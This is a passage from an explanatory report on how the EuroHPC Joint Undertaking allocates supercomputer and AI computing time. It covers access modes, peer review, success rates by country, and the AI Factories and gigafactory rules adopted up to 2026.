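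The second exception is for emergencies. If the Union asks, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access to its machines for work that the Union considers essential in a health, climate or other crisis, or for its security and defence. This is stronger than the 2018 rule, under which the board "may" grant time without a call in an emergency, and whose preamble mentioned a small percentage of access time. The COVID-19 pandemic came between the two laws, and the second law's preamble cites it as proof of what supercomputers can do in a crisis. EuroHPC's director can act on a request without waiting for a special competition like the one PRACE had to set up in March 2020.

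The 2021 regulation doesn't cap the hours that emergencies can take. It also leaves unclear whether those hours come only from the Union's share, although the article is about that share. A long crisis could therefore displace a lot of ordinary research. The mention of defence also loosened the restriction to civil uses. The 2018 regulation required "an exclusive focus on civil applications", while the 2021 regulation requires only that use "focus on civilian applications" and makes an exception for these requests.

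The third exception lets the governing board grant time to users in any country, and to international organisations, in "duly justified cases" and with the Union's interests in mind. Outsiders have no right to this time. According to the preamble, access for other countries should rest mainly on reciprocity, so a country that opened its own machines to European researchers would have a stronger case.

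Researchers outside Europe may find it easier to get time from the hosting state or consortium. The rules on where users must live or work apply to the Union's share of the time and include nothing about the host's share. The host therefore seems free to give its own hours to a foreign partner, as long as it follows the machine's general conditions of use. State A in the example could offer researchers outside Europe a tenth of its time, 2.6 million node hours a year, without showing the board that this served the Union's interests.

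## EuroHPC's calls in operation, 2021 to 2026

EuroHPC began allocating time in April 2021, and its first competition for large awards closed that December. By October 2025 it had awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects (Wood 2025, *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*). Most of these projects must have been small. Like PRACE, EuroHPC lets researchers try out a machine before they compete for a large amount of time on it.

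### Four sizes of award

Scientists can apply in four main ways, which EuroHPC calls access modes, and it has other modes for AI work. The table compares the four on LUMI-C, the part of the Finnish machine LUMI with ordinary processors. The sizes come from *Calls for Access & Peer-Review*, a talk by a EuroHPC programme officer (Meštrović, 2023), and may have changed since. The deadlines come from EuroCC Greece's *EuroHPC JU announced 2026 call deadlines for access to high-performance computing resources* and, for Extreme Scale, from EuroHPC JU.

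| Access mode | Node hours on LUMI-C | Length | Deadlines in 2026 | Time from deadline to access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 7,000 | 2 or 3 months | First of each month | 2 weeks |
| Development | 15,000 | 6 or 12 months | First of each month | 2 weeks |
| Regular | At least 37,000 | 12 months | 30 March, 4 September | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | At least 390,000 | 12 months | 4 May, 19 October | Up to 6 months |

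Benchmark awards are for timing a program on a new machine, and Development awards are for adapting or improving it. Everyone who gets one receives the same number of hours on a given machine. EuroHPC checks the paperwork and the technical case but doesn't ask scientists to rank the proposals, so Wood can promise access two weeks after the monthly deadline.

Regular and Extreme Scale awards are for the research itself. The University of Stuttgart's *EuroHPC*, a guide for its researchers, says applications are usually about ten pages long and need good benchmark results. A newcomer who applied for a Benchmark award on 1 January 2026 could have started testing in mid-January, finished in mid-March, met the Regular deadline on 30 March and begun her research at the end of July. If her tests had overrun by a month, she would have had to wait for the September deadline and begin her research in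 January 2027.

In 2024 EuroHPC cut the Regular competition from three rounds a year to two, which made such delays more likely. A group that missed the Extreme Scale deadline on 4 May 2026 can't start before 1 April 2027. PRACE's applicants faced the same eleven-month wait in 2019.

The award sizes also leave gaps. In 2023 a Development award on the CPU nodes of Karolina, the Czech machine, was 15,000 node hours, while the smallest Regular request was 80,000. A project that needed 40,000 fit neither mode on Karolina, although it could have requested that amount on LUMI-C. At the upper end, EuroHPC offered about 300,000 node hours on Leonardo's GPU nodes in each Regular round, but the smallest Extreme Scale request there was 420,000, so a project that needed 350,000 had to change its size or use another machine.

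EuroHPC gave most of the time on its largest machines to the largest projects. On LUMI-C, it offered almost 4 million node hours in each Extreme Scale round, compared with 377,000 in each Regular round. An Extreme Scale round could still take at most ten projects there, because each had to request at least 390,000 node hours.

### From PRACE's review to EuroHPC's

PRACE ran the first competitions, having agreed to organise the review on EuroHPC's behalf when the first EuroHPC machines opened. EuroHPC JU took over at the end of 2022, saying it did so because it owned a growing number of machines. It thanked PRACE for its help and did not criticise its work. The handover was gradual, and applicants were still submitting proposals through PRACE's website in May 2023.

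EuroHPC's peer-review team is small. *EuroHPC JU State of Play on Available Systems & Access Calls* (Guerreiro, 2024) lists four people, including Guerreiro herself. Outside scientists and the computing centres assess the applications. PRACE still ran the application system under its 2024 contract, but EuroHPC later invited bids for a review platform, and its governing board approved one in 2026 (EuroHPC JU's *Documents*).

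The Extreme Scale review closely follows PRACE's, including the applicant's right to reply. The Regular review is shorter. In it, rapporteurs report to a panel for their field, and a "super panel" meets after the field panels. Applicants cannot correct a reviewer's mistake at any stage, which saves time but removes a safeguard.

EuroHPC also changed how proposals are judged. PRACE told applicants that scientific excellence alone decided the outcome. EuroHPC's reviewers give up to five points each for excellence, for innovation and impact, and for the quality and efficiency of the plan. A proposal needs at least three points on each criterion and at least ten in total.

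At EuroHPC, a proposal that scores 5 for excellence and 3 on each of the other two criteria gets 11 points, the same as one that scores 3 for excellence and 4 on each of the others. PRACE's stated rule would have put the first one ahead. PRACE also had no stated reason to prefer the flood model over an equally good physics calculation. Under EuroHPC's scoring the flood model could win on its impact, although "innovation and impact" is broad enough to include impact on physics. A proposal that scores 5, 5 and 2 fails at EuroHPC because of the 2, despite its total of 12.

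A resource allocation panel then fits the ranking to the hours on each machine. Meštrović shows how with an invented machine that has 80 million core hours to give:

| Rank | Points | Core hours requested (millions) | Core hours awarded (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 14 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 10 | 70 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 40 | 0 |

The third proposal passed the quality threshold but got nothing, because the first two used up the supply. EuroHPC puts oversubscription in this example at 60 per cent, because the machine could not provide 120 million of the 200 million hours requested. Applicants asked for two and a half times the supply. Both figures overstate the competition among good proposals, since 50 million of the requested hours were for projects that failed on quality. Without those, demand was a little under twice the supply.

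EuroHPC also reserves 75 per cent of the time in these two modes for academic science, 20 per cent for industry and 5 per cent for public administration. PRACE's later calls gave companies priority on 10 per cent.

After the panel meets, the governing board adopts the list. In 2026, for example, it approved the winners of the seventh Extreme Scale round (EuroHPC JU). Governments sit on this board, so they have a say in each final decision.

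### Two competitions for one machine

EuroHPC's calls cover only the Union's share of each machine. On Karolina this is 35 per cent, according to IT4Innovations' *Gain access to European supercomputers including Karolina*. Karolina's roughly 720 ordinary nodes could yield at most 6.3 million node hours a year, of which EuroHPC would allocate 2.2 million and the Czech side 4.1 million. On LUMI, EuroHPC allocates half and the ten consortium countries the rest. Researchers apply to different judges for each share, but their programs run on the same nodes.

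A chemist in Brno, in the Czech Republic, can apply for time on Karolina through both the national competition and EuroHPC's. She has the same two routes to LUMI, because the Czech Republic paid for part of it. On the other EuroHPC machines, she can compete for the Union's share. She can also turn to the national competition if her project is the wrong size for EuroHPC's access modes or if she misses a EuroHPC deadline.

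A chemist in Nicosia has fewer options, because Cyprus hosts no EuroHPC machine and is not one of the ten countries that funded LUMI. She can compete for the Union's share of every machine on the same terms as her Czech colleague, but on Karolina and LUMI that is her only regular route. She could use a host's share only if the host gave her access or she joined a project led from one of the funding countries. If she needs 40,000 node hours, the gaps between EuroHPC's allocation sizes matter more to her than to the chemist in Brno.

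Researchers get time on machines in other countries this way. Özgür Uğur of NewMind AI, a Turkish company, developed AI tools for lawyers partly on Karolina's GPUs, with time from a EuroHPC call, and won a EuroHPC prize for the resulting paper (IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025*). IT4Innovations' *Europe at full supercomputing power* describes two earlier prizewinners. Ramon Brasser, of the Konkoly Observatory in Hungary, used Vega in Slovenia to study how planets form, and Agnieszka Janiuk, of the Polish Academy of Sciences, simulated collisions between stars and black holes on LUMI.

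Janiuk may have used the second route. By November 2024, no project led from Poland had won a Regular or Extreme Scale award, but Poland had its own share of LUMI. She may have used that share or a smaller EuroHPC award.

### Who applied and who won

The 2,334 projects in Wood's total averaged about 62,000 node hours each. Guerreiro reports that by November 2024 EuroHPC had made 289 larger awards: 75 Extreme Scale, 189 Regular and 25 in a mode for AI and data-intensive work. These projects received 90 million node hours, an average of 311,000 each. The Extreme Scale projects were about a quarter of the 289 but got 70 per cent of the hours.

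Guerreiro also shows how many proposals came from each country, which PRACE's statistics had left out. The table covers selected countries and counts each proposal under the country of the project leader's institution.

| Country | Hosted a working EuroHPC machine | Proposals | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Yes | 92 | 73 | 79% |
| Spain | Yes | 46 | 31 | 67% |
| Germany | No | 42 | 28 | 67% |
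| Sweden | No | 38 | 24 | 63% |
| France | No | 35 | 23 | 66% |
| Portugal | Yes | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Denmark | No | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| Finland | Yes | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Poland | No | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Slovenia | Yes | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Czech Republic | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Luxembourg | Yes | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| All countries | – | 427 | 289 | 68% |

Reviewers were still assessing the rounds of September and October 2024. If the chart includes those proposals, the real success rates were higher.

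Proposals from host countries succeeded 71 per cent of the time, and those from other countries 65 per cent. Without Italy, the hosts' success rate falls to 62 per cent, slightly below that of the non-hosts. These rates are better evidence of neutrality than PRACE's figure for foreign projects, though they don't account for differences in the quality of the proposals. The chart also counts projects rather than hours, although the average Extreme Scale award was six times the size of the average Regular award.

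Italian groups led a quarter of all winning projects. They also submitted the most proposals of any country to PRACE's COVID-19 competition, so they may simply be more used to applying.

The small host countries, by contrast, hardly took part. Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Luxembourg submitted four proposals between them in nearly three years, and Bulgaria, which hosts Discoverer, doesn't appear in the chart. Their researchers may have had enough time from the national shares, which would have left more of the time in EuroHPC's calls to researchers from elsewhere. Or they may have lacked projects large enough for EuroHPC's minimum sizes, which would mean that having a machine at home had not yet produced many groups able to compete for large awards.

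EuroHPC had 35 participating states by April 2025. Twelve of them had won none of these awards by November 2024. Six, including Latvia, Malta and Serbia, had apparently never applied, and the other six had submitted only 12 proposals between them. Switzerland was not a participating state but had succeeded with all eight of its proposals. Britain won six awards from ten proposals. After Brexit, its researchers could still apply for time on the EU's Horizon 2020 machines.

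Of the winning projects, 29 per cent were in physics, 27 per cent in engineering, mathematics and computer science, and 24 per cent in chemistry and materials. Another 11 per cent were in Earth system science and 9 per cent in the life sciences. Men led 85 per cent of the projects. Guerreiro doesn't separate academics from companies and public bodies, so her figures don't show how much of its reserved time each group used.

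Destination Earth, the planet-modelling project, is a large user that doesn't compete for time. In 2022 EuroHPC granted it special access to LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and MeluXina. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) selected the project again for 2025 and 2026. Any time it uses reduces what is left for the competitions.

### Demand for each machine

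The first Extreme Scale round, which closed in December 2022, has the fullest published figures. EuroHPC JU's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2022* (2023) counts 40 proposals, of which 36 passed the check of their paperwork and 25 won time. Meštrović gives the hours in millions of core hours:

| Part of machine | Offered | Requested | Requested ÷ offered | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI, GPU nodes | 689 | 1,753 | 2.5 | 689 |
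| Leonardo, GPU nodes | 189 | 464 | 2.5 | 200 |
| LUMI, ordinary nodes | 827 | 1,071 | 1.3 | 759 |

Overall, applicants asked for 1.9 times the supply, about the same as PRACE's long-run average. Demand was much stronger for GPUs than for ordinary processors. A scientist whose program could use either would have faced less competition on LUMI's ordinary nodes.

EuroHPC left 68 million core hours on those ordinary nodes unawarded, although applicants had asked for more than was available. That would have been enough for one more Extreme Scale project, going by the 2023 minimum sizes. The remaining proposals may have scored too low or been too large. On Leonardo, EuroHPC awarded 11 million core hours more than it had offered, so the centre must have found extra time or expected some projects to use less than their full award.

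After the November 2022 round of the Regular competition, EuroHPC had no Regular time left on LUMI-C, Discoverer, the GPU nodes of Karolina or either part of Vega. According to the annual report, 79 projects from 21 countries won Regular awards in that first year, but the report's own chart of winners by country shows 103 projects from 17 countries.

All these figures count hours awarded, so they don't show how many of those hours researchers left unused. EuroHPC's hosts have to send data on use to the governing board every January, so the board should know, but the section on access in the 2022 annual report gives only hours offered, requested and awarded.

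The missing figure also can't be worked out from the size of the machines. The nodes in operation in October 2025 could yield about 206 million node hours a year if they never stopped, and EuroHPC's share would be between 72 million and 103 million. The 145 million node hours it had awarded since 2021 therefore equal 1.4 to 2 years of that share. But the machines opened at different times, the largest ones from 2022 on, so this doesn't show that EuroHPC wasted machine time.

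### What the Commission and the auditors examined

The European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025) called EuroHPC "an open and transparent instrument" because eligible researchers, companies and public authorities can apply for time. The Commission did not examine who won time, how oversubscribed each machine was, or whether the winners used their hours.

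The Commission is also poorly placed to judge this arrangement, because it proposed EuroHPC, provides much of its money and sits on its board. It used a study by outside consultants but wrote the evaluation itself. In it, the Commission says, for example, that before EuroHPC there were 27 national programmes and "no European supercomputers". It is true that no supercomputers were owned at the European level, but PRACE had given researchers across Europe access to its hosts' largest machines for more than a decade.

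Its main measure of success was computing power. The supercomputers in the EU that appear in the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest machines, had almost 16 times as much computing power in 2024 as in 2017. The EU total includes national machines that EuroHPC had no part in buying, so not all of the growth is due to EuroHPC. The United States' total grew faster, from 2.4 times the EU's to 2.7 times. On this measure the EU widened its lead over Japan and overtook China, but the Commission notes that China no longer reports all its machines.

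The Commission did criticise EuroHPC's administration. EuroHPC's website made it hard to find past results and analyse project data. Research grants took an average of 251 days from the deadline to signature, partly because many partners also had to apply for national money. These grants are separate from EuroHPC's calls for computer time, which need no matching money from the applicant's government. The Commission also admitted that it had caused almost two years of uncertainty by not making clear whether countries could use EU recovery funds to pay their part.

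By November 2026 EuroHPC had added a "Results" section to its website, with lists of awarded projects and success stories (EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026)). The section addresses part of the criticism, though EuroHPC may not have added it for that reason.

EU rules also required EuroHPC to plan for a future without money from the next EU research programme. The plan was due by the end of 2025. PRACE's loss of its EU grants suggests that such planning matters.

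The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances, audited EuroHPC's accounts for 2021 but not access to its machines. In its annual report, EuroHPC described the auditors' feedback as mostly positive, "with some places to grow and implement changes", but didn't list the changes. In the same report, the governing board said it knew of no critical risks in the main processes and internal controls, while the executive director, Anders Dam Jensen, noted that EuroHPC still had to put its risk management and internal control strategy fully in place. Neither statement is about how fairly EuroHPC chose projects. EuroHPC had 23 staff at the end of 2022 and was taking over project review from PRACE.

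### Moving between centres

Each EuroHPC machine has its own procedures and tools for identifying users, allocating hours and scheduling jobs, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. A researcher who wins time on LUMI one year and Karolina the next therefore needs a new account and has to learn how the new centre runs jobs. She also has to move her data, install or rebuild her software, and time her program again before she can apply for a large award.

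Even finding the right instructions can be difficult. The University of Stuttgart's guide describes the calls as PRACE's and gives review times of two and three months, where EuroHPC gives four and six. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open* gave the first Extreme Scale deadline of 2026 as 27 April, a week earlier than the date on EuroHPC's own page. Listing the deadline too early would have done little harm, but listing it too late could have delayed an applicant by half a year.

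EPICURE, a EuroHPC support project, opened a website in 2025 that brings together information about the machines and how to apply. EPICURE's specialists also help users adapt their programs and manage their data, as PRACE's High Level Support Teams did.

The EuroHPC Federation Platform is meant to deal with the separate accounts and tools. EuroHPC signed the contract in December 2024, and a consortium led by the Finnish centre CSC began work the next month. CSC's *Report of the board of directors and financial statements 2024* (2025) says the platform will give users uniform access to machines in different countries. EuroHPC launched the platform in April 2026.

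Users can log in to the connected machines with one identity. The platform also has a shared catalogue of software and tools that make it easier to manage allocations and transfer data. Ducznal's *EuroHPC Infrastructure* describes plans to add web browser access and a "smart scheduler" that would help run work with several steps.

The platform may not cover every machine yet. Ducznal's plan was for the first release to connect all the EuroHPC supercomputers then in operation, but at the launch ServerNews reported only that it connected "a number of" them and didn't name any. A second release, planned for the last quarter of 2026, was to add AI Factories and quantum computers.

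A single login also doesn't remove the differences in hardware. LUMI's GPUs come from AMD, while those in Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 come from Nvidia. Most of the nodes in Deucalion, the Portuguese machine, use the same type of ARM processor as Japan's Fugaku. A program written for Nvidia's chips may need weeks of work before it runs well on LUMI. The software catalogue helps people who use common programs already installed at a centre, but a group that has written its own code still has to adapt and test it for each type of machine.

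## Computing time for AI: EuroHPC's new rules, 2024 to 2026

EuroHPC modelled its main competitions on PRACE's, and they suit people who run simulations. A climate group often knows a year ahead which calculation it wants to run, and it can wait four or six months for a decision. A start-up that trains AI models usually can't wait that long, because the model it plans to adapt may be out of date by then.

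The competitions posed other problems for small AI companies. Reviewers score scientific excellence, which is hard to show for a commercial product. IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), slides from the Czech national centre, gives the smallest Regular request on LUMI's GPU nodes as 20,000 node hours. With four GPUs in a node, that is 80,000 GPU hours, far more than a company needs to try out an idea. Since 2021 EuroHPC's rules had let small companies develop their own products on its machines for free, but they had no quick way to apply.

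EuroHPC's first remedy was a separate call for AI and data-intensive projects. Stylianou, of the support centre EuroCC Cyprus, describes how it worked in 2024. Two experts scored each proposal, without panel meetings or a ranking. Proposals that scored above a threshold received a fixed number of node hours for 12 months, in order of arrival. The call had six deadlines a year, and the review took a month. By November 2024, the call had produced 25 awards.

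EuroHPC gained this speed by no longer comparing proposals with each other. Suppose 100,000 node hours are left, and three proposals that each need 50,000 arrive one after another and score 10, 11 and 15. If all three pass the threshold, the first two get all the hours and the third gets none, even though it scored highest. This does no harm as long as there are enough hours for every proposal that passes. But in the call that replaced this one, EuroHPC JU (2025) warns applicants that parts of some machines may be unavailable because of high demand.

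### The AI Factories amendment

In 2024 the EU amended EuroHPC's regulation to create AI Factories, computing centres that combine an AI-oriented supercomputer with data, training and support staff. AIwire (2024) reported the terms governments agreed in May. The EU could pay up to half the cost of buying and running an AI supercomputer, a rate it had previously offered only for the largest machines. Each centre would open a "one-stop shop" for users. The governments also asked EuroHPC's governing board to write special access rules, including dedicated access for start-ups and small companies.

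The board added AI Factories to EuroHPC's work on 25 July 2024, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking amends Work Programme* (2024). Two years later there were 19, but several were still waiting for their new machines. In January 2026, Axner (2026) listed the machines for Stuttgart and Linköping as in procurement and those for Poznań and Vienna as in preparation. EuroHPC did not publish its approval of the Poznań tender until November 2026. The new access rules therefore applied mainly to supercomputers that EuroHPC already had.

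### Four ways to apply

Companies can apply in three ways, and scientists have one of their own. The sizes in the table come from IT4I.

| Access mode | Meant for | Size | Length | Decision | Who decides, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small companies and beginners in industry | 5,000 GPU hours | 1 to 3 months | 2 working days | Staff check eligibility and technical feasibility |
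| Fast Lane | Small companies that have used supercomputers before | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU hours | 1 to 3 months | 4 working days | Staff check technical feasibility |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 2 weeks, with two deadlines a month | An expert group scores innovation and impact |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Academics, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node hours | 6 months | 1 month, with six deadlines in 2026 | AI and technical experts score excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of the plan |

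A Playground award is enough to run about two GPUs for three months. The largest Fast Lane award can run 23 GPUs for three months, and the largest Large Scale award can run 274 GPUs for a year. EuroHPC expects its biggest AI Factories to have about 25,000 AI processors each. A machine of that size could provide all the computing time in the largest award in four days.

According to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), companies fill in a short form and face no competitive selection. Fast Lane also handles applications in order of arrival, and EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* adds expert support from the chosen centre. Experts judge the merits of a company's project only if the company requests more than 50,000 GPU hours, and even then they don't score its scientific excellence.

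EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) lets some applicants skip this evaluation. Companies that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for start-ups, pass without further review and have priority. The same applies to EU-funded research projects in the science mode, although the call itself states that experts will review all proposals. Another funder's approval can therefore replace the review, whereas under PRACE it may have helped a group indirectly.

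EuroHPC limits how much time the AI modes can take. Industrial projects can have up to 30 per cent of the Union's share of a machine, and scientific AI projects up to 25 per cent. The Union has half of LUMI, so these limits come to 15 and 12.5 per cent of the whole machine. At least 45 per cent of the Union's share remains for simulations and for special users such as Destination Earth.

The four modes leave a gap for academics with small AI projects. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* restrict the industrial modes to applicants from industry. A company that needs 10,000 GPU hours could get them through Fast Lane in four working days, but a university researcher can't use that mode. The smallest award in the science mode is 80,000 GPU hours on a machine with four GPUs per node. A Development award might be large enough, but it doesn't cover the research itself.

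The FAQs list 44 countries and territories as eligible for EuroHPC's older machines. Seventeen are outside the EU, including Britain, Israel, Switzerland, Tunisia and Ukraine. The United States, Canada and Japan are not on the list.

It isn't clear how many companies and scientists have used these modes, because the project total from EuroHPC JU (2025) combines all its access modes, including those for simulations. The warning about high demand suggests that the science mode has plenty of applicants. It doesn't show whether industrial users have come near their 30 per cent limit, or whether those who got hours used them.

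### Gigafactories: who pays and who gets the time

In July 2025 the European Commission proposed much larger facilities, called AI gigafactories. Its *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) argued that even the best AI Factories could develop only "middle-range" models. The next generation of models would need at least three to four times as many processors.

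The Commission consulted governments, companies and public investors but carried out no impact assessment. It considered the amendment too narrow to need one, and described it as the only way to keep a commitment its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had made that February. This is a weak reason, since the amendment let private companies run publicly supported machines and keep most of the computing time.

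The Council of the European Union adopted the law, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, in January 2026. The Union can pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, or commit in advance to buying computing time worth the same amount. One or more Participating States must at least match the Union's contribution. A consortium, which can include companies, investors and public bodies, pays the rest of the investment and all the running costs.

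Time still follows payment, but the calculation now leaves out running costs. In an invented example, the computing equipment costs €3 billion and running it for five years costs €1.5 billion:

| Payer | Equipment (€ millions) | Running costs (€ millions) | Share of total cost | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 510 | 0 | 11% | 17% |
| Host state | 510 | 0 | 11% | 17% |
| Consortium | 1,980 | 1,500 | 77% | 66% |

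The public payers get 34 per cent of the time for less than a quarter of the cost. EuroHPC's first regulation treated the hosts of smaller supercomputers the same way, and the EU corrected this in 2021. Now the consortium bears the extra cost and has to recover it from paying customers.

Buying time in advance could give the Union a different share of the machine's time, because the regulation limits what the Union can spend but doesn't set a price per hour. If the consortium includes electricity and staff in its price, the Union's €510 million will buy less than 17 per cent of the time.

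Either way, the share open to users across Europe is much smaller than the 35 to 50 per cent on EuroHPC's supercomputers. The number of processors open to them could still be larger, since 17 per cent of a gigafactory with 100,000 processors is 17,000, while half of a 25,000-processor supercomputer is 12,500.

A state can pay its share with EU recovery or regional funds, as it can for supercomputers. To use recovery funds, it had to transfer them to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026, before EuroHPC had chosen any gigafactory. If EuroHPC then rejects the state's project, the money can still go to that project, without a Union contribution, or to another AI or quantum investment.

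EuroHPC's governing board sets the conditions for using the Union's computing time. Much the same users get free access as on EuroHPC's supercomputers, including small and growing companies that are developing their own products. The board must also reserve capacity for EU-funded research and give it priority in scheduling. Only EU member states share the governments' half of the votes on these conditions, so Norway and Turkey, which belong to EuroHPC but not to the EU, cannot vote on them.

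The European Parliament (2025) suggested adding to the preamble that frontier models might present "new societal risks" and that regions should develop them safely. The adopted preamble includes neither statement. The regulation also reserves no computing time for AI safety research, though the board can make special rules for projects it considers strategic for the Union.

### Access from outside Europe

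Each gigafactory will have a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that helped pay for the gigafactory. The consortium needs this body's approval before making any access agreement with an organisation from a third country that might raise concerns about the Union's "strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security". It also needs approval to change the gigafactory's ultimate ownership or move critical assets out of the EU.

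Read literally, the approval rule covers hours that belong to a state or to the consortium, as well as the Union's share. This is stricter than the rules for EuroHPC's supercomputers, under which a host seems free to give its own hours to a foreign partner. The regulation doesn't define which agreements "might raise concerns", so a cautious consortium would probably submit all of them.

A third country can make access easier by signing a cooperation agreement with EuroHPC. The agreement would specify which of the country's organisations may join a consortium and which may use the gigafactories.

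### Giving national time without credit

The regulation also lets an EU member state give EuroHPC some of its own computing time in two ways. One is to hand over part of its share of a EuroHPC supercomputer, AI Factory or gigafactory, under an arrangement that fixes the amount and duration. EuroHPC must use these hours mainly for research and innovation by start-ups and small companies.

The other way is to give time on a national machine that has a "EuroHPC AI and Compute Infrastructure Seal". EuroHPC awards the seal to a new national facility if the state asks and the machine performs at least as well as "any of the established EuroHPC supercomputers". This could mean the weakest of them or all of them. The first reading is more likely, because few national machines could match an exascale machine like JUPITER in Germany. Vega, in Slovenia, would be easier to match. It ranked 266th in the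 world in November 2024, according to EuroHPC's slides.

EuroHPC adds the hours from both routes to the Union's share, but doesn't count them towards what the donating state owes. PRACE did credit its hosts for their time, as an in-kind contribution. A state that gives EuroHPC €10 million of computing time must still pay its full contribution, and users in other countries will probably win most of the donated hours, as they could under PRACE.

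Governments therefore have little reason to give hours they could use themselves. The seal adds little incentive, because a state can get it, and have its machine connected to EuroHPC's network, without giving any time. The preamble calls only for available time that the state hasn't already committed. This suits a state with a new machine that its users aren't yet ready to fill, but such spare time may not last when GPUs are in such demand.

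A government might still give computing time to win goodwill, or to support a scheme that also helps its own start-ups. But as of late November 2026, no state seems to have announced a gift by either route.

### Free time for open frontier models

EuroHPC can also use the EU's time on AI Factories and gigafactories to support what the regulation calls "open-frontier AI models". It must choose the projects through a competition open to the whole EU. The winners get the time free and must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. Governments can add hours for these projects, again without credit.

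Here lawmakers chose the goal, and EuroHPC chooses the projects that serve it. PRACE's ordinary competition had no way to steer time like this.

The regulation leaves important rules to EuroHPC. The regulation doesn't define "open" or "frontier", so EuroHPC could require competition winners to release a model's weights (the numbers set in training), its training data or both. It also doesn't guarantee any number of computing hours. Granted AI, a directory of grants, mentions a "EuroHPC Frontier AI Grand Challenge", which may be the first such competition, but gives no terms or winners.

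### The gigafactory call of July 2026

All the governments voted for the regulation on 16 January 2026, one day after the vote opened. Ten of them added a critical statement, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). The ten were Austria, Czechia, Denmark, France, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden.

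These governments supported gigafactories but objected to how the Commission was preparing them. A state had to commit to paying its share before the call opened, which was then weeks away. Yet the Commission hadn't shown them drafts of the procurement agreement, the call or the hosting agreement. The governments wanted time to check the legal texts and make sure the gigafactories would meet their technical, security and financial requirements.

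They got more time than the Commission had planned. The European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2026 as the intended opening of the call, but it opened on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* lists 18 member states that had signed the joint procurement agreement. Eight of the ten critics had signed, but Austria and the Netherlands had not. Bulgaria, Luxembourg and Slovenia, which all host EuroHPC supercomputers, had not signed either.

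EuroHPC and the 18 states chose to buy computing time together. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes these public buyers as an "anchor customer" whose purchases should reduce the risk for private investors. The call has two lots, and ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the number of processors each requires.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
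|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per project, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money per project, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Processors, phase one | As many as in Europe's most powerful AI Factory | About twice as many |
| Processors, phase two | Three times as many | At least four times as many |

If EuroHPC fills every place, the EU will pay up to €5 billion and the states will match it. The Commission expects at least another €20 billion from private investors. A lot 1 project can start at the size of an existing AI Factory, so it will meet the Commission's original definition of a gigafactory only after its second phase.

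Critics soon raised concerns about the funding. Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion was committed, the most the EU would pay for phase one of all seven projects. EuroHPC says most of the funding will come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Under the 2026 regulation, the EU can contribute at most €4.1 billion to EuroHPC, excluding additional funds, and that must also pay for supercomputers and research.

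*Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, from the Bulgarian news site Fakti, reports further complaints that people in the industry made to the portal Reporter. They said that the 34 per cent of public money covered only AI chips, not buildings, networks, software, staff or electricity. The regulation's term, "overall computing infrastructure", is broader than they suggested, but their basic complaint is sound, since the consortium bears all the running costs.

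They also doubted that enough companies wanted to rent computing power to train their own models. The call reportedly requires gigafactories to divide their capacity equally between training models and running them, while the critics put current demand at 30 per cent for training and 70 per cent for running. A consortium could then be left with training capacity it can't sell. Fakti's account is second-hand, and companies negotiating for public money have a reason to complain about the terms. But they would also lose money if they built a gigafactory and were right about demand.

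Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had expected four or five proposals in its first, informal call in 2025 but received 77, covering 60 sites. The proposals came from groups that wanted public support to build gigafactories and had made no commitments, so they are weak evidence that customers will rent the machines.

Stan also noted that the chips would be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. It hopes steady demand from the gigafactories will encourage Europeans to design their own processors, and later make them.

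Three days before the November deadline, ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reported that it had moved to 3 December for the large projects and 4 February 2027 for the medium-sized ones. Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" but said that member states had asked for it to arrange financing and contracts. She added in Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* that some countries still had to organise their budgets and that parliaments had to take decisions. Governments had warned in January that they needed more time before making binding commitments.

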